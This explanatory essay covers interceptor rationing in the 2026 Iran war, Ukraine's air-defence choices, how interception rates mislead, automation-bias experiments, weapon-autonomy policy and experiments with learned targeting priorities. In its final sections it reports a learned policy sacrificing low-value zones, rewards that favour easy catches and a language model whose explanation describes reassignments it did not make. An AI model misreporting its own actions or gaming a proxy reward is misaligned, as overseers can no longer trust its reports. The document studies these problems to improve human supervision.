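It is also unclear who, or what, made the choice. Ynet writes that the air defence force decides under a policy, set by the air force commander, that takes account of stocks and available batteries. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* calls the decision "largely automated" and says officials stressed that the system makes it. Calcalist says the air defence command decides "dynamically", which could describe software, officers or both. Even if software picked David's Sling that evening, it was applying a policy on how to weigh a scarce Arrow against a better chance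 of stopping the missile, and the air force commander is responsible for that policy.

The military denied that it was short of interceptors. About a week before the strikes, officials told Fabian that they had prepared for a long war and had used fewer interceptors than expected. This may be true, but rationing would also explain the lower use. Cicurel notes that the government approved 2.6 billion shekels of emergency defence purchases hours after a press report of a critical shortage.

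The air force also pointed out that David's Sling had previously intercepted the same type of missile, and that the defences had stopped 92 per cent of about 440 missiles since the war began. A senior air force official told Israeli television that interception was "a statistical issue" and that nobody had been negligent. The earlier successes are relevant, but the air force did not say how many attempts they came from. The 92 per cent is weak evidence of David's Sling's reliability because it combines the results of every system. For example, if Arrow and the American systems had stopped 380 of 400 missiles and David's Sling only 25 of 40, the overall rate would still be 92 per cent.

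A similar case had occurred on 1 March, the second day of the war, when a missile killed nine people in the town of Beit Shemesh. Ynet (2026) reported that the air force fired several other interceptors at the missile but no Arrow, which senior officials said would have had a significantly better chance of stopping it. The crews may already have been saving Arrows because stocks had not recovered from 2025, or the Arrow batteries may have been busy with other missiles.

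Officials and first responders said that residents of Arad and Dimona had several minutes' warning and that many of the injured had not gone to a shelter. This helps explain the number of injuries but does little to justify the choice of interceptor, because the air force knows that some people will not take shelter and should allow for that when estimating the harm.

### American stocks and Ortal's account

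Gulf states and American forces had to ration interceptors too. According to the congressional study reported by Globes, Patriot batteries defending the Gulf fired 943 interceptors in four days, about as many as American factories make in 18 months. By late March, Cicurel estimated, Bahrain might have used 87 per cent of its Patriot stock and Saudi Arabia about 10 per cent of its various interceptors. He cautions that these figures depend on uncertain estimates of each country's initial stock. If they are roughly right, a missile heading for Bahrain could have gone unopposed while interceptors sat unused in Saudi Arabia. Cicurel recommends that US commanders assign the best available interceptor to each threat, whichever country it is heading for, though governments that bought interceptors to protect their own people might object.

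In July the think tank CSIS estimated that the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors left, roughly a third of its pre-war stock, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). It estimated that 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors remained, down from 452 before the war. Two months earlier CSIS had assumed a pre-war THAAD stock of about 400, according to The War Zone, so the pre-war figure is also uncertain.

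In an interview with Ynet that month, Eran Ortal suggested that shortages were making American criteria stricter. He did not directly explain why the American standard had been so much broader than Israel's, but he said that designers originally built interceptors to stop a limited number of very expensive nuclear weapons. Protecting a wide area makes sense against nuclear weapons, because a near miss can still destroy a city, but applying the same standard to hundreds of conventional missiles uses up interceptors on missiles that would have landed in the desert.

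Israel's choice to fire at large warheads but not small bombs is partly discriminatory interception, because it depends on the type of weapon. Ortal suggests that the Americans discriminate by place instead, and he thinks stricter criteria could explain some of the Iranian hits on infrastructure in the Gulf.

CSIS made a similar forecast in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, where Park writes that low stocks "may force" the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions. Army Times (2026) explains that this could mean engaging only the highest-value threats. Neither source reports an order to do so.

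Ortal also cautions that a stricter standard cannot explain every hit. In July a missile killed American soldiers at a base in Jordan, in a building that was almost certainly inside a protected zone. Iran had damaged several radars and may have learned to fly its missiles in ways that make them harder to stop. Less accurate defences and more selective ones would both produce more hits in the Gulf. An outsider could not tell the two apart without knowing which missiles the crews had chosen not to engage.

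If heavy fighting resumes, Ortal expects Gulf states to waste fewer interceptors and to use cheap drones against drones, as Ukraine does. Patriot has no comparable substitute against ballistic missiles.

### Ukraine's choices between cities, power stations and the front

Ukraine has had too few interceptors since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. On 11 April 2024 Russian missiles destroyed the Trypilska power station, the largest in the Kyiv region. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the American broadcaster PBS that 11 missiles had been heading for the plant. He said Ukrainian crews shot down seven before running out of interceptors, and the other four destroyed it.

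The crews intercepted seven of the 11 missiles, or 64 per cent, but the plant was a total loss. In such a case, the asset-based objective is a better guide than the number of missiles intercepted. If the crews had known at the start that they could not stop all 11, they might have done better to save the interceptors for a place they could protect completely. But they may well not have known, and few officers would want to justify letting the first seven through.

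Ukraine has to divide its air defences between the front and its cities. Leaked Pentagon documents from February 2023 forecast that it would run out of missiles for its main Soviet-made systems within about three months, which would expose its troops to Russian aircraft. Ukraine has at times moved Patriot batteries away from the cities to shoot down those aircraft, including jets that drop glide bombs from many kilometres behind the front. In March 2024 a Russian strike in the Donetsk region destroyed launchers that analysts identified as Patriot.

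A battery near the front protects fewer people at any moment than one outside Kyiv, and it is more likely to be lost. But each jet it shoots down will drop no more bombs, and a front that holds keeps the towns behind it out of range. A rule that ranks threats by how soon they will hit a defended asset leaves out both benefits. Commanders have to choose between the two locations when they station the battery, before the software has any threats to rank.

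Foreign governments also decide how much Ukraine can protect. In June 2024 the United States moved Ukraine ahead of other countries waiting for Patriot interceptors. According to Ortal, it had stopped sending them by July 2026, which he connects with the need to save enough for a possible war with China. Ukraine conserves its Patriots partly by using cheap interceptor drones against Russia's Shahed attack drones.

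### The interception rate as a proxy

Officials quote the interception rate more than any other number, but it has several faults as a measure of protection. The rate is usually interceptions divided by engagements, so a defence can raise it by not engaging difficult or less valuable targets.

The definition of the official interception rate can also change without notice. By 27 March 2026 the Israeli military had acknowledged 39 hits by ballistic missiles, according to an analyst quoted by The New Arab. That is 9 per cent of about 450 missiles, close to the 8 per cent not intercepted under the official rate of 92 per cent. For 2026, the military may therefore have counted every missile that hit nothing important as intercepted, including any that broke up by themselves. Calculated the same way, the final totals of 90 impacts and 550 missiles give an interception rate of 84 per cent.

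A running average also hides recent changes. Iran had fired about 300 missiles at Israel by mid-March and 440 by 22 March. If 3 per cent of the first 300 and 27 per cent of the next 140 hit populated areas, about 47 did so in total. On those figures, 89 per cent of all the missiles missed populated areas, but only 73 per cent of the last 140 did. The second percentage would be more useful to someone deciding whether to sleep in a shelter.

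Interception figures also don't reflect damage from debris. When David's Sling hits a missile at low altitude, the fragments fall on Israel, but the interception still counts as a success. A security official told Calcalist that impact sites from shrapnel covered the country and that "those damages are hardly being counted at all". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Air Force fires Iron Dome at fragments from Iranian missile*, in July 2026 Iron Dome fired at fragments of an Iranian missile that an American ship had already intercepted, which could be miscounted as two successes against one missile.

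In this invented example, leaving villages off the defence's map raises both the rate and the harm. An enemy fires 60 rockets at a town and 40 at nearby villages. The defence has 100 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of stopping a rocket, and time for one round of firing. Each hit injures ten people in the town or three in a village. If the map includes the villages, the crew fires one interceptor at each rocket. If the map leaves them out, the crew fires two interceptors at each of 40 rockets heading for the town and one at each of the other 20 heading there.

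| | Villages on the map | Villages off the map |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets engaged | 100 | 60 |
| Average number intercepted | 80 | 54.4 |
| Interception rate | 80% | 91% |
| Hits on the town | 12 | 5.6 |
| Hits on the villages | 8 | 40 |
| People injured | 144 | 176 |

With the same attack and the same interceptors, removing the villages from the map raises the interception rate by 11 percentage points but leads to 32 more people being injured. If a hit on a village injured only one person, the smaller map would instead reduce injuries from 128 to 96. The smaller map's interception rate is 91 per cent in both cases, so the rate does not show which map would lead to fewer injuries. A commander whose superiors judge the defence by its interception rate would have a reason to choose the smaller map in both cases. There is no public evidence that any commander has done so for that reason.

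### Censorship and interested sources

Nearly all the figures for Israel come from its military, which has an interest in reassuring the public and in not helping Iran correct its aim. AP's *Israel says Iran is using cluster munitions* (2026) reports that the authorities normally restrict information about hits and damage. By late March the military had not reported the size of each attack, the number of interceptions or the systems used, according to Ynet. Some of this secrecy is justified, for the same reason that Britain hid where the V-1s were landing.

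Independent researchers can fill some of the gaps with residents' videos of explosions and with pictures from Jordan, where a photographer can record interceptors that Israeli censors don't want discussed. But a video rarely shows where a missile would have landed, and if no interceptor appears, viewers can't tell whether the crew held fire, had run out of interceptors or never saw the missile. JINSA's figures are more detailed because it had access to Israeli officials, but that access doesn't make them more independent. Iran has good reason to exaggerate its hits.

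American announcements can be even less informative. On 28 July 2026 US Central Command said its forces had intercepted every missile in an Iranian attack, but it did not say which areas Iran had targeted, according to The Straits Times' *US military intercepts Iran missiles* (2026).

The most important missing data are how many missiles were deliberately not engaged by each defence, where its software predicted they would land, and where they landed. Without these data, an outsider who learns that a missile that no one tried to intercept hit a village cannot tell whether the software misjudged its path or somebody had decided not to defend the village.

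## Experiments and design rules for human supervision

Governments usually respond to concerns about automated air defence by promising that a person supervises it. How much that person can correct depends on whether the weapon needs approval to fire, what the screen shows, how many seconds remain, and what officers decided before the attack.

### Approval, veto and settings made in advance

The same weapon can often work with a human in the loop, who must approve firing, or on the loop, who can only veto it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's combat system. Patriot's semi-automatic mode and Aegis's Auto SM setting require a person's approval to fire, while Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's Auto-Special setting give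 the person only a veto.

If the supervisor is distracted or undecided, a system that needs approval holds fire, while a system with only a veto shoots. Choosing between them therefore means choosing whether to risk missing a hostile track or firing on one that isn't hostile. Firing by default makes sense only if the chance that an unchecked track is hostile exceeds the firing threshold described earlier, F / (F + L).

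Officers also decide in advance what the supervisor will see. Aegis crews can let the software query IFF within a chosen area and label tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile. Another setting, Drop-Track, removes tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for being false, such as weather clutter. This keeps the screen readable, but the supervisor cannot question the tracks it removes.

Aircraft makers have faced similar choices. According to Kahn and colleagues, Airbus software refuses commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe limits, while Boeing's warns the pilots but lets them override it. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records. Under an air-defence version of the Airbus approach, a battery could not fire into an airline route without a code from headquarters. This would protect airliners from a frightened crew, but also shield an attacker who flew along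 the route.

Either approach can fail if the operators don't know what the software will do. Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could push the nose down, and did not explain it properly to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Similarly, the Patriot officer who readied the launchers in 2003 did not realise that the batteries were on automatic.

### How many seconds remain for a veto

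Suppose that a rocket takes 35 seconds from launch to impact. An interceptor needs 12 seconds to reach it and must do so at least six seconds before impact, so the last moment to fire is 17 seconds after launch. The battery takes one second to carry out a command. (All these times are invented, and a real battery's would vary with range.)

| Event | Seconds after launch | Seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
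| Radar detects the rocket | 5 | 30 |
| Computer has a steady track | 7 | 28 |
| Computer has classified the rocket and predicted its impact area | 11 | 24 |
| Supervisor's last chance to act | 16 | 19 |
| Last moment to fire | 17 | 18 |
| Interceptor reaches the rocket | 29 | 6 |
| Impact | 35 | 0 |

The supervisor has five seconds, from second 11 to second 16. That is close to the "under seven seconds" the Israeli military has cited for Iron Dome's crews. If finding the track and reading its label takes three seconds, the supervisor has two left to think.

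If the other intervals stay the same, a longer or shorter flight changes the time for supervision by the same amount. A rocket that flies for a minute leaves the supervisor 30 seconds, and one that flies for 30 seconds leaves no time. With a 28-second flight, the last chance to intercept comes before the computer has finished predicting where the rocket will land, so the battery has to fire on a rougher forecast or let the rocket fall.

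The supervisor has that long to veto only if the software waits before firing. If it fires as soon as its prediction is ready, the supervisor has no time to object before launch, and can stop the engagement afterwards only if the crew can still destroy or divert the interceptor. A system described as having a human on the loop may therefore give that human no useful veto.

A longer veto period, though, can use up the time needed for a second shot. Against the one-minute rocket, the last moment to fire is 42 seconds after launch. If the crew needs three seconds to check the result of one shot and launch another, the first interceptor must leave by 27 seconds to allow a second shot, which limits the veto period to 15 seconds. Using the full 30 seconds would leave time for only one shot, and with a kill probability of 0.8 the chance of stopping the rocket would fall from 96 to 80 per cent. Somebody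 has to decide how much protection to give up for more time to review the decision, and the right balance will be different when the sky is empty than when it is full of airliners.

When several rockets arrive at once, a supervisor who needs three seconds to check each one can check only one in a five-second window. The crew could approve a whole group by pressing one button, but they would then be approving the software's general judgement rather than examining each shot.

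### What experiments have found about automation bias

Psychologists distinguish between two kinds of error that automation bias can cause, errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they had been told that the instruments contradicting it were always right.

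These large effects were measured only when the aid was wrong. Suppose an aid misses one event in 100 and people always respond to the events it reports. They would miss 41 per cent of that 1 per cent, or about 0.4 per cent of all events, compared with 3 per cent without the aid. So a supervisor can rely too much on a machine and still do better with it than without it. Relying too much is more dangerous if the machine's rare mistakes are also the worst ones, such as mistaking an airliner for a missile.

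In 2004, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, studied a task closer to weapon assignment. Participants used software to redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, deciding under time pressure which missile should go to which new target. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who received it made significantly less accurate choices than people whose software left more of the comparison to them. Both groups had the final say, but asking for approval evidently did not make people examine the alternatives.

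Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman found something similar in 2007, when 18 participants matched friendly units with enemy targets in a simulated command post. In some trials the software only organised the information, and in others it recommended a decision. When the software was right 80 per cent of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. When it was right only 60 per cent of the time, both kinds of help did harm. The researchers advised designers of imperfect software to let users inspect the underlying data. This is good advice for a crew deciding about an aircraft several minutes away, but a person with two seconds to think, as in the rocket example, could not usefully inspect anything.

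The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023; journal publication 2024), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. They judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the way the AI was described also affected how much people relied on it.

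The pattern suggests that a short course could make operators worse by giving them confidence without skill. But the researchers measured what people already knew about AI rather than teaching them, so people who knew more may also have differed in other ways. The evidence on how to describe the AI is stronger because the researchers controlled the description.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point. The West Point group's trust in AI more closely matched the AI's reliability, and the group was less prone to automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on the subject from a military population, and credits training in decision-making and AI with reducing the risk. Training may be the cause, but West Point also selects its students carefully, and this comparison cannot separate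 the two effects.

In a 2010 review of earlier research, however, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. The two results are compatible if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. They may also differ because the tasks did, since judging a piece of advice once, with nothing else to do, is easier than noticing an error while watching several screens.

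### How well the participants represent air-defence crews

Members of the public have never studied radar tracks or worked under rules of engagement, and they know that a wrong answer won't kill anyone. Real crews have training, colleagues and other sources of information, which should help, but they also have to deal with fear, fatigue and superiors. It is hard to say which way these differences shift the results overall.

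The frequency of errors is a bigger problem. In an experiment the computer has to be wrong fairly often to give researchers something to measure. A participant who has seen three mistakes in 20 trials knows to expect more, whereas a crew might watch a good system for months without seeing one. Experiments therefore probably understate how hard it is to stay suspicious of such a system. However, crews that saw many false tracks in Iraq did learn to doubt Patriot.

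A better experiment would put working crews through weeks of ordinary shifts in a realistic simulator and insert one false track without warning. It would be expensive because each crew would provide only one result. If 20 of 40 crews fired at the false track, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 34 to 66 per cent. That would be precise enough to show a serious weakness in supervision, but not to compare two similar displays.

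Even such a study would miss errors made higher up. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that military AI can create risks through senior officers' decisions about how the organisation will use it, as well as through operators who trust it too much. The paper suggests testing teams in the laboratory. The Patriot crews of 2003 inherited broad missile criteria, so testing only the soldiers at the console would have revealed only part of the problem.

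### Patriot, Aegis and the shrinking role of operators

CSET's comparison of Patriot and Aegis is useful because the two systems have similar functions but belong to different services. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, on the grounds that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help to identify a track, and they can do this by hand even in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may well be faulty.

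The same manual also shows that a human-centred approach may do little to protect a silent aircraft. It tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate the contact, but if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who obeys will fire for the same reason as software that treats silence as hostile, so the rule matters more than whether a person or a computer applies it.

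The CSET paper concludes that neither service's approach prevents disaster, since the Army had the Patriot accidents in Iraq and the Navy had the USS Vincennes. It recommends that organisations review their policies regularly as the technology changes. The conclusion is sound, but a handful of accidents is too few to show how much of the difference between the services comes from policy. The accidents were also 15 years apart, and the Patriot crews were guarding against ballistic missiles while the Vincennes was fighting boats. The later inquiry into the Gettysburg also found that Navy crews are not reliably sceptical.

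For their 2021 study *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts drew on their catalogue of 28 air-defence systems and on several shootdowns. They argue that as designers automated more of the work, operators across the field changed from active controllers into supervisors who do very little most of the time. In a crisis, these supervisors must quickly judge a complex system they may not understand. Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control: operators must know how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice.

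The conditions are sensible and would have helped the Patriot crews. The evidence for a general trend is weaker because the catalogue relies on public descriptions. A manufacturer's brochure may list an automatic mode that crews rarely use. The accident reports are better evidence of what operators did, but they cover only cases that went badly. Less manual work can also help operators. A display that showed the airliner climbing would have helped the Vincennes crew.

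### When there is no time for approval

Supporters of automatic modes reply that an enemy can fire faster than people can decide. In a saturation attack, which sends more threats than the defence can handle at once, requiring approval for every shot could mean losing the base. This argument is stronger when more of the declared threats are real.

Suppose software declares 100 tracks to be threats and the crew has time to check 40. The table shows what happens to the other 60 if the system fires at them by default instead of holding fire, assuming a kill probability of 0.8.

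| Share of unchecked tracks that are hostile | Extra threats stopped | Friendly or civilian aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.6 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 45.6 |

When 95 per cent of tracks are hostile, firing by default is the better policy unless a false engagement is more than 19 times as bad as a leak. When only 5 per cent are hostile, firing by default is justified only if a leak is more than 19 times as bad as a false engagement. The argument for automatic fire is therefore strong during a barrage of ballistic missiles and very weak in a war like the one in Iraq in 2003.

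Human judgement also fails, as it did on the Vincennes, and a supervisor can reject correct shots as well as mistaken ones. Suppose a supervisor stops 60 per cent of mistaken engagements but also blocks 5 per cent of correct ones. If ten of 1,000 declared threats are false, the supervisor prevents six mistaken shots and blocks about 50 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a false engagement is more than about eight times as bad as a leak. If 100 of the 1,000 are false, the supervisor prevents 60 mistaken shots and blocks 45 correct ones, which is worthwhile if a false engagement is more than three-quarters as bad as a leak.

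These figures support changing the mode to suit the threat. A battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles during an attack but need approval to engage anything that might be an aircraft. This depends on classifying targets correctly, which did not happen with the Tornado. An officer must also decide when to change modes, and everyone at the consoles must know which mode is on.

### The American directive and the United Nations talks

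American policy accounts for attacks that leave no time for approval. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may rank them by priority.

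The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before they enter service.

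Operator-supervised defences do not need this senior review if they target equipment ("materiel"), not people, and protect bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, from saturation attacks or attacks that leave little time to respond. They still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary approval process. The exemption covers the usual work of Phalanx and probably most uses of Patriot's automatic mode. It is less clear whether it would cover a battery that fired automatically to defend a city, because it refers to "installations with personnel" and does not mention towns.

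Several of the directive's rules address faults that investigators found in Patriot. Displays must show which actions the operator has to take, which the system will take by itself, and the system's status. Such a display might have shown the officer in 2003 that readying a launcher would fire it. The armed services must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. This rule might have helped at Dhahran if somebody had noticed the change and acted on it.

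The 2023 wording may not last. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that respect the chain of command. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by AI recommendations that a person accepts, and questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks. In early September, as the deadline approached, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* treated the update as still to come. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text since.

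Clearer definitions would be a modest improvement. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, which wait for a person to choose the target, with operator-supervised weapons, which do not. Patriot can be either, depending on its mode, so a single label for the whole weapon gives little information about who decides.

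Governments have not agreed on binding international rules on autonomous weapons. The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus. At their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, countries including the United States and Russia blocked the start of treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

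The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

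A future agreement need not ban automatic missile defence. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. It proposed restricting others by target, place, duration and situation, and requiring human supervisors who can intervene in time. A ship's gun that shoots only at missiles far out at sea could meet those conditions fairly easily, but it would be much harder for a battery beside a busy airport. The experts will also have to decide what counts as intervening "in time" when the supervisor has five seconds to act.

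### Wrong identifications and wrong priorities

A supervisor can correct a wrong identification because the evidence concerns one track. For example, the aircraft may be climbing, its speed may be too low for a missile, or the ship's IFF may be broken. Given time and a suitable display, a good officer can notice such evidence and stop the shot, as officers did for the second F/A-18 in 2003.

Wrong priorities are harder to see. In the example of two towns and two interceptors, a target-based rule fires one interceptor at each of the two missiles heading for town A, although using both to defend B would save more. The supervisor sees two correctly identified missiles heading for a town and has no reason to object. Vetoing one shot would make matters worse unless the software reassigned the spare interceptor to B, because A would be lost despite the other shot. To correct the mistake, the supervisor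 would have to compare whole plans, and most displays for approving shots are not built for that.

If the software decides to leave a threat alone, the supervisor may never get to review that decision. Suppose a rocket is heading for a village that the map shows as open ground. An approval system requires permission to fire but not to hold fire, so the rocket lands without anyone having approved the decision. Designers could add a list of threats the software would ignore, with a button to engage them anyway. But 875 rockets fell on open ground in Israel in November 2012, and a crew that had to confirm each one would soon do so without looking. Showing only the threats near houses would shorten the list, but the software would need an accurate map of the houses, which it lacks in this case.

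Crews sometimes have enough time to change a priority. An Arrow officer dealing with a missile from Iran has minutes, and might know that a base on the defended list is empty or that people are sheltering in an unlisted building. It would be foolish to forbid the officer to use that knowledge. Letting crews overrule the list because they disagree with it is riskier. One officer might favour a home town and another a former unit, and nobody outside the control room could hold them to a common standard.

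The people who approve the list are better placed to correct it, because a bad priority shows up across many decisions. If the battery does not engage one rocket that lands in a village, the cause could be a forecast error. If it engages none of 40 rockets that land there, but most of those heading for similar houses elsewhere, the map is probably wrong.

Directive 3000.09 mostly guards against shots that should not have been fired, and gives little help with threats that the software wrongly ignores. It treats minimising failures as reducing "unintended engagements", which are uses of force against people or things that commanders did not mean to attack, so ignoring a threat does not count as one. The directive does require data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and under that rule an auditor could inspect a map of defended areas.

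## Experiments with learned priorities

If a machine learns a prioritization rule instead of following one that people wrote, an auditor may have no map or table of weights to inspect.

Researchers have tried three ways of producing such a rule. In imitation learning, experts do the task and the program adjusts itself until it makes the same choices. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to increase a numerical score called a reward. The third way, prompting a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text), needs no new training. The user describes the situation and asks for a decision, and the priorities come partly from the instructions and partly from the model's earlier training.

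### Copying experts in a ship-defence game

Experts often find it hard to explain how they decide. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues avoided this problem by recording what experts did while defending a simulated ship against missiles (*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, 2018). The team had first published the method in 2016.

Suppose an expert player has ten possible actions and picks one. The program compares the chosen action with each of the nine others, on features such as how soon the threat would arrive, and labels the chosen one as better. From many such comparisons it learns to predict which of any two actions the expert would prefer, and so to rank the available actions. It needs few demonstrations because each decision provides several comparisons. If a game has 20 such decisions, 15 games provide 2,700 comparisons.

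After training on 15 perfect games, the program did better than the average expert in a statistically significant share of scenarios. This is less surprising given that the program copied experts at their best and was compared with their ordinary play. Somebody had to decide what counted as a perfect game, so the method still depended on a judgement about what the defence was for.

The researchers then used the learned rule as a starting point for an exact search for the best plan. The rule made the search up to 9.5 times faster, and the search could solve problems twice as complex as those the experts had demonstrated. In this version, the experts' habits save time, but the objective that people gave the search determines which plan is chosen.

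Experts also disagree. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) says they use different rules of thumb that are efficient but not optimal, and warns that older methods assume everyone demonstrates the same rule. In the earlier example of two towns and two interceptors, an expert who values town A at 100 would fire at both missiles heading for A, while one who values it at 70 would fire both interceptors at the missile heading for B. A program that learned from both experts and chose each shot separately would fire one interceptor towards each town about half the time. Neither expert would do that, because A would then certainly be hit. The 2019 method learns each expert's style instead of blending them, but somebody must then choose which style the battery will use.

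### Rewards for protecting places and for hitting targets

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates 50 drones attacking an area 200 metres across. Four fixed weapons defend three zones, worth 2, 5 and 10. The weapons never run out of ammunition but need time to turn and recharge, so time is the scarce resource.

The reward is zero when no drone hits a zone. Otherwise it is "the negative sum over all impacting drones" of each drone's explosive power multiplied by the value of the zone it hits. If power runs from 1 to 3, a low-power drone hitting the most valuable zone subtracts 10 points, while a high-power drone hitting the least valuable one subtracts 6. If the program can stop only one of them, it should therefore stop the low-power drone and let the bigger explosion happen. Palmas lists using "sacrificial zones"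 to shield more valuable ones among the behaviours that emerged from training.

Over 500 simulated attacks, the learned policy let through 40.70 per cent of the possible damage, compared with 52.14 per cent for a hand-written rule. It also kept its weapons busier, so some of the improvement may come from less idle time between targets rather than better priorities.

The hand-written rule may have been a weak baseline, however. It takes a drone's distance from each zone, divides it by the zone's value and radius, adds up the three results and divides the total by the drone's explosive power. The rule engages the drone with the lowest score first. The formula adds 1,000 for drones already out of action, so a high score must mean low priority. Dividing by value gives less weight to distance from the more valuable zones, so the score depends mostly on how close a drone is to the least valuable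 one. By the printed formula, a low-power drone above the centre of the zone worth 2 scores 0.92, and a high-power drone above the centre of the zone worth 10 scores 0.98. The rule would engage the low-power drone first, although the other would do 15 times as much damage.

Palmas describes the rule as giving priority to important zones, so this looks like a mistake in either the formula or the rule. If the program matches the formula, the experiment shows that learning can beat a badly written rule, which is a much weaker result than beating a good one. Palmas has published the code, so anyone can correct the rule and repeat the comparison.

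The reward also leaves out a good deal:

- Every object in the simulation is hostile, so the program never learns to avoid a false engagement.
- Shots are free, so it has no reason to save any for a later attack.
- A fifth hit on a zone costs as much as the first, even if the first four have destroyed everything there.
- A drone that lands outside the three zones costs nothing, whoever may live there.

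Palmas proposes using the program to advise a human operator. But the fastest drones can reach a zone in under five seconds, so nobody could approve each choice in such an attack, and the operator would have to judge the policy beforehand.

Other researchers reward interceptions directly. In *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025), a defender earns 10 points for catching its assigned attacker and another 10 for each unit of distance it closes. It loses 0.01 points per time step and 0.03 for getting too close to a fellow defender. This is a reasonable way to teach pursuit, but no part of the reward depends on what the attacker would have hit. If designers used the same reward to decide which attackers to pursue, the program would favour easy catches, as a commander might if superiors looked only at the interception rate.

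### Asking a language model to assign interceptors

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (November 2025), Autenrieb and Ostermann, two engineers at the German Aerospace Center, tested GPT-4o-mini on weapon assignment. GPT-4o-mini is a small OpenAI language model from 2024, far weaker than those available now. At intervals, their software sent it a written description of the battle, with the distances and closing speeds between interceptors and targets, the time until each target reached its asset, each target's threat level, and each asset's priority, such as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. They prompted the model to protect high-priority assets, prefer close and urgent targets, and avoid changing assignments without a clear advantage. It replied with a list of numbers matching interceptors to targets.

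The test was one simulated scene with ten interceptors, ten targets that did not manoeuvre, and three assets. The defence intercepted every target within 290 seconds. Three conventional methods achieved similar results: the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching; mixed-integer programming, which can handle more complicated constraints; and an auction in which interceptors bid for targets.

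This is very weak evidence that the model can set priorities. The defence had ten interceptors for ten targets, so it never had to leave an asset exposed. The Hungarian algorithm also supplied the opening assignment, and the prompt discouraged changes. The model kept its assignments the same throughout, so it could have succeeded largely by repeating the answer it received.

In a harder test based on the two-town example, researchers could ask the model to assign two interceptors against three missiles, with town B worth 60 and town A's value rising from 50 to 130 in small steps. A good allocator would switch from B to A when A's value reaches 90. Researchers could also reword each question to see whether the model switches at the same value each time.

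Autenrieb and Ostermann present the absence of preset weights as an advantage, because engineers find such weights hard to tune. People still supplied the threat levels and asset priorities, but the method removed the explicit formula for trading them off against distance and time, which is the part an auditor would most want to see.

The model's explanations may not fill the gap. In the engineers' illustration of a possible reply, the assignments are the same as before, but the explanation describes interceptors 4 and 8 as reassigned. The illustration may not be real output, but a crew would still need to check for this kind of mismatch. Each query takes one to two seconds, which would use up a good part of a five-second veto period.

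### Matching the priorities of military medics

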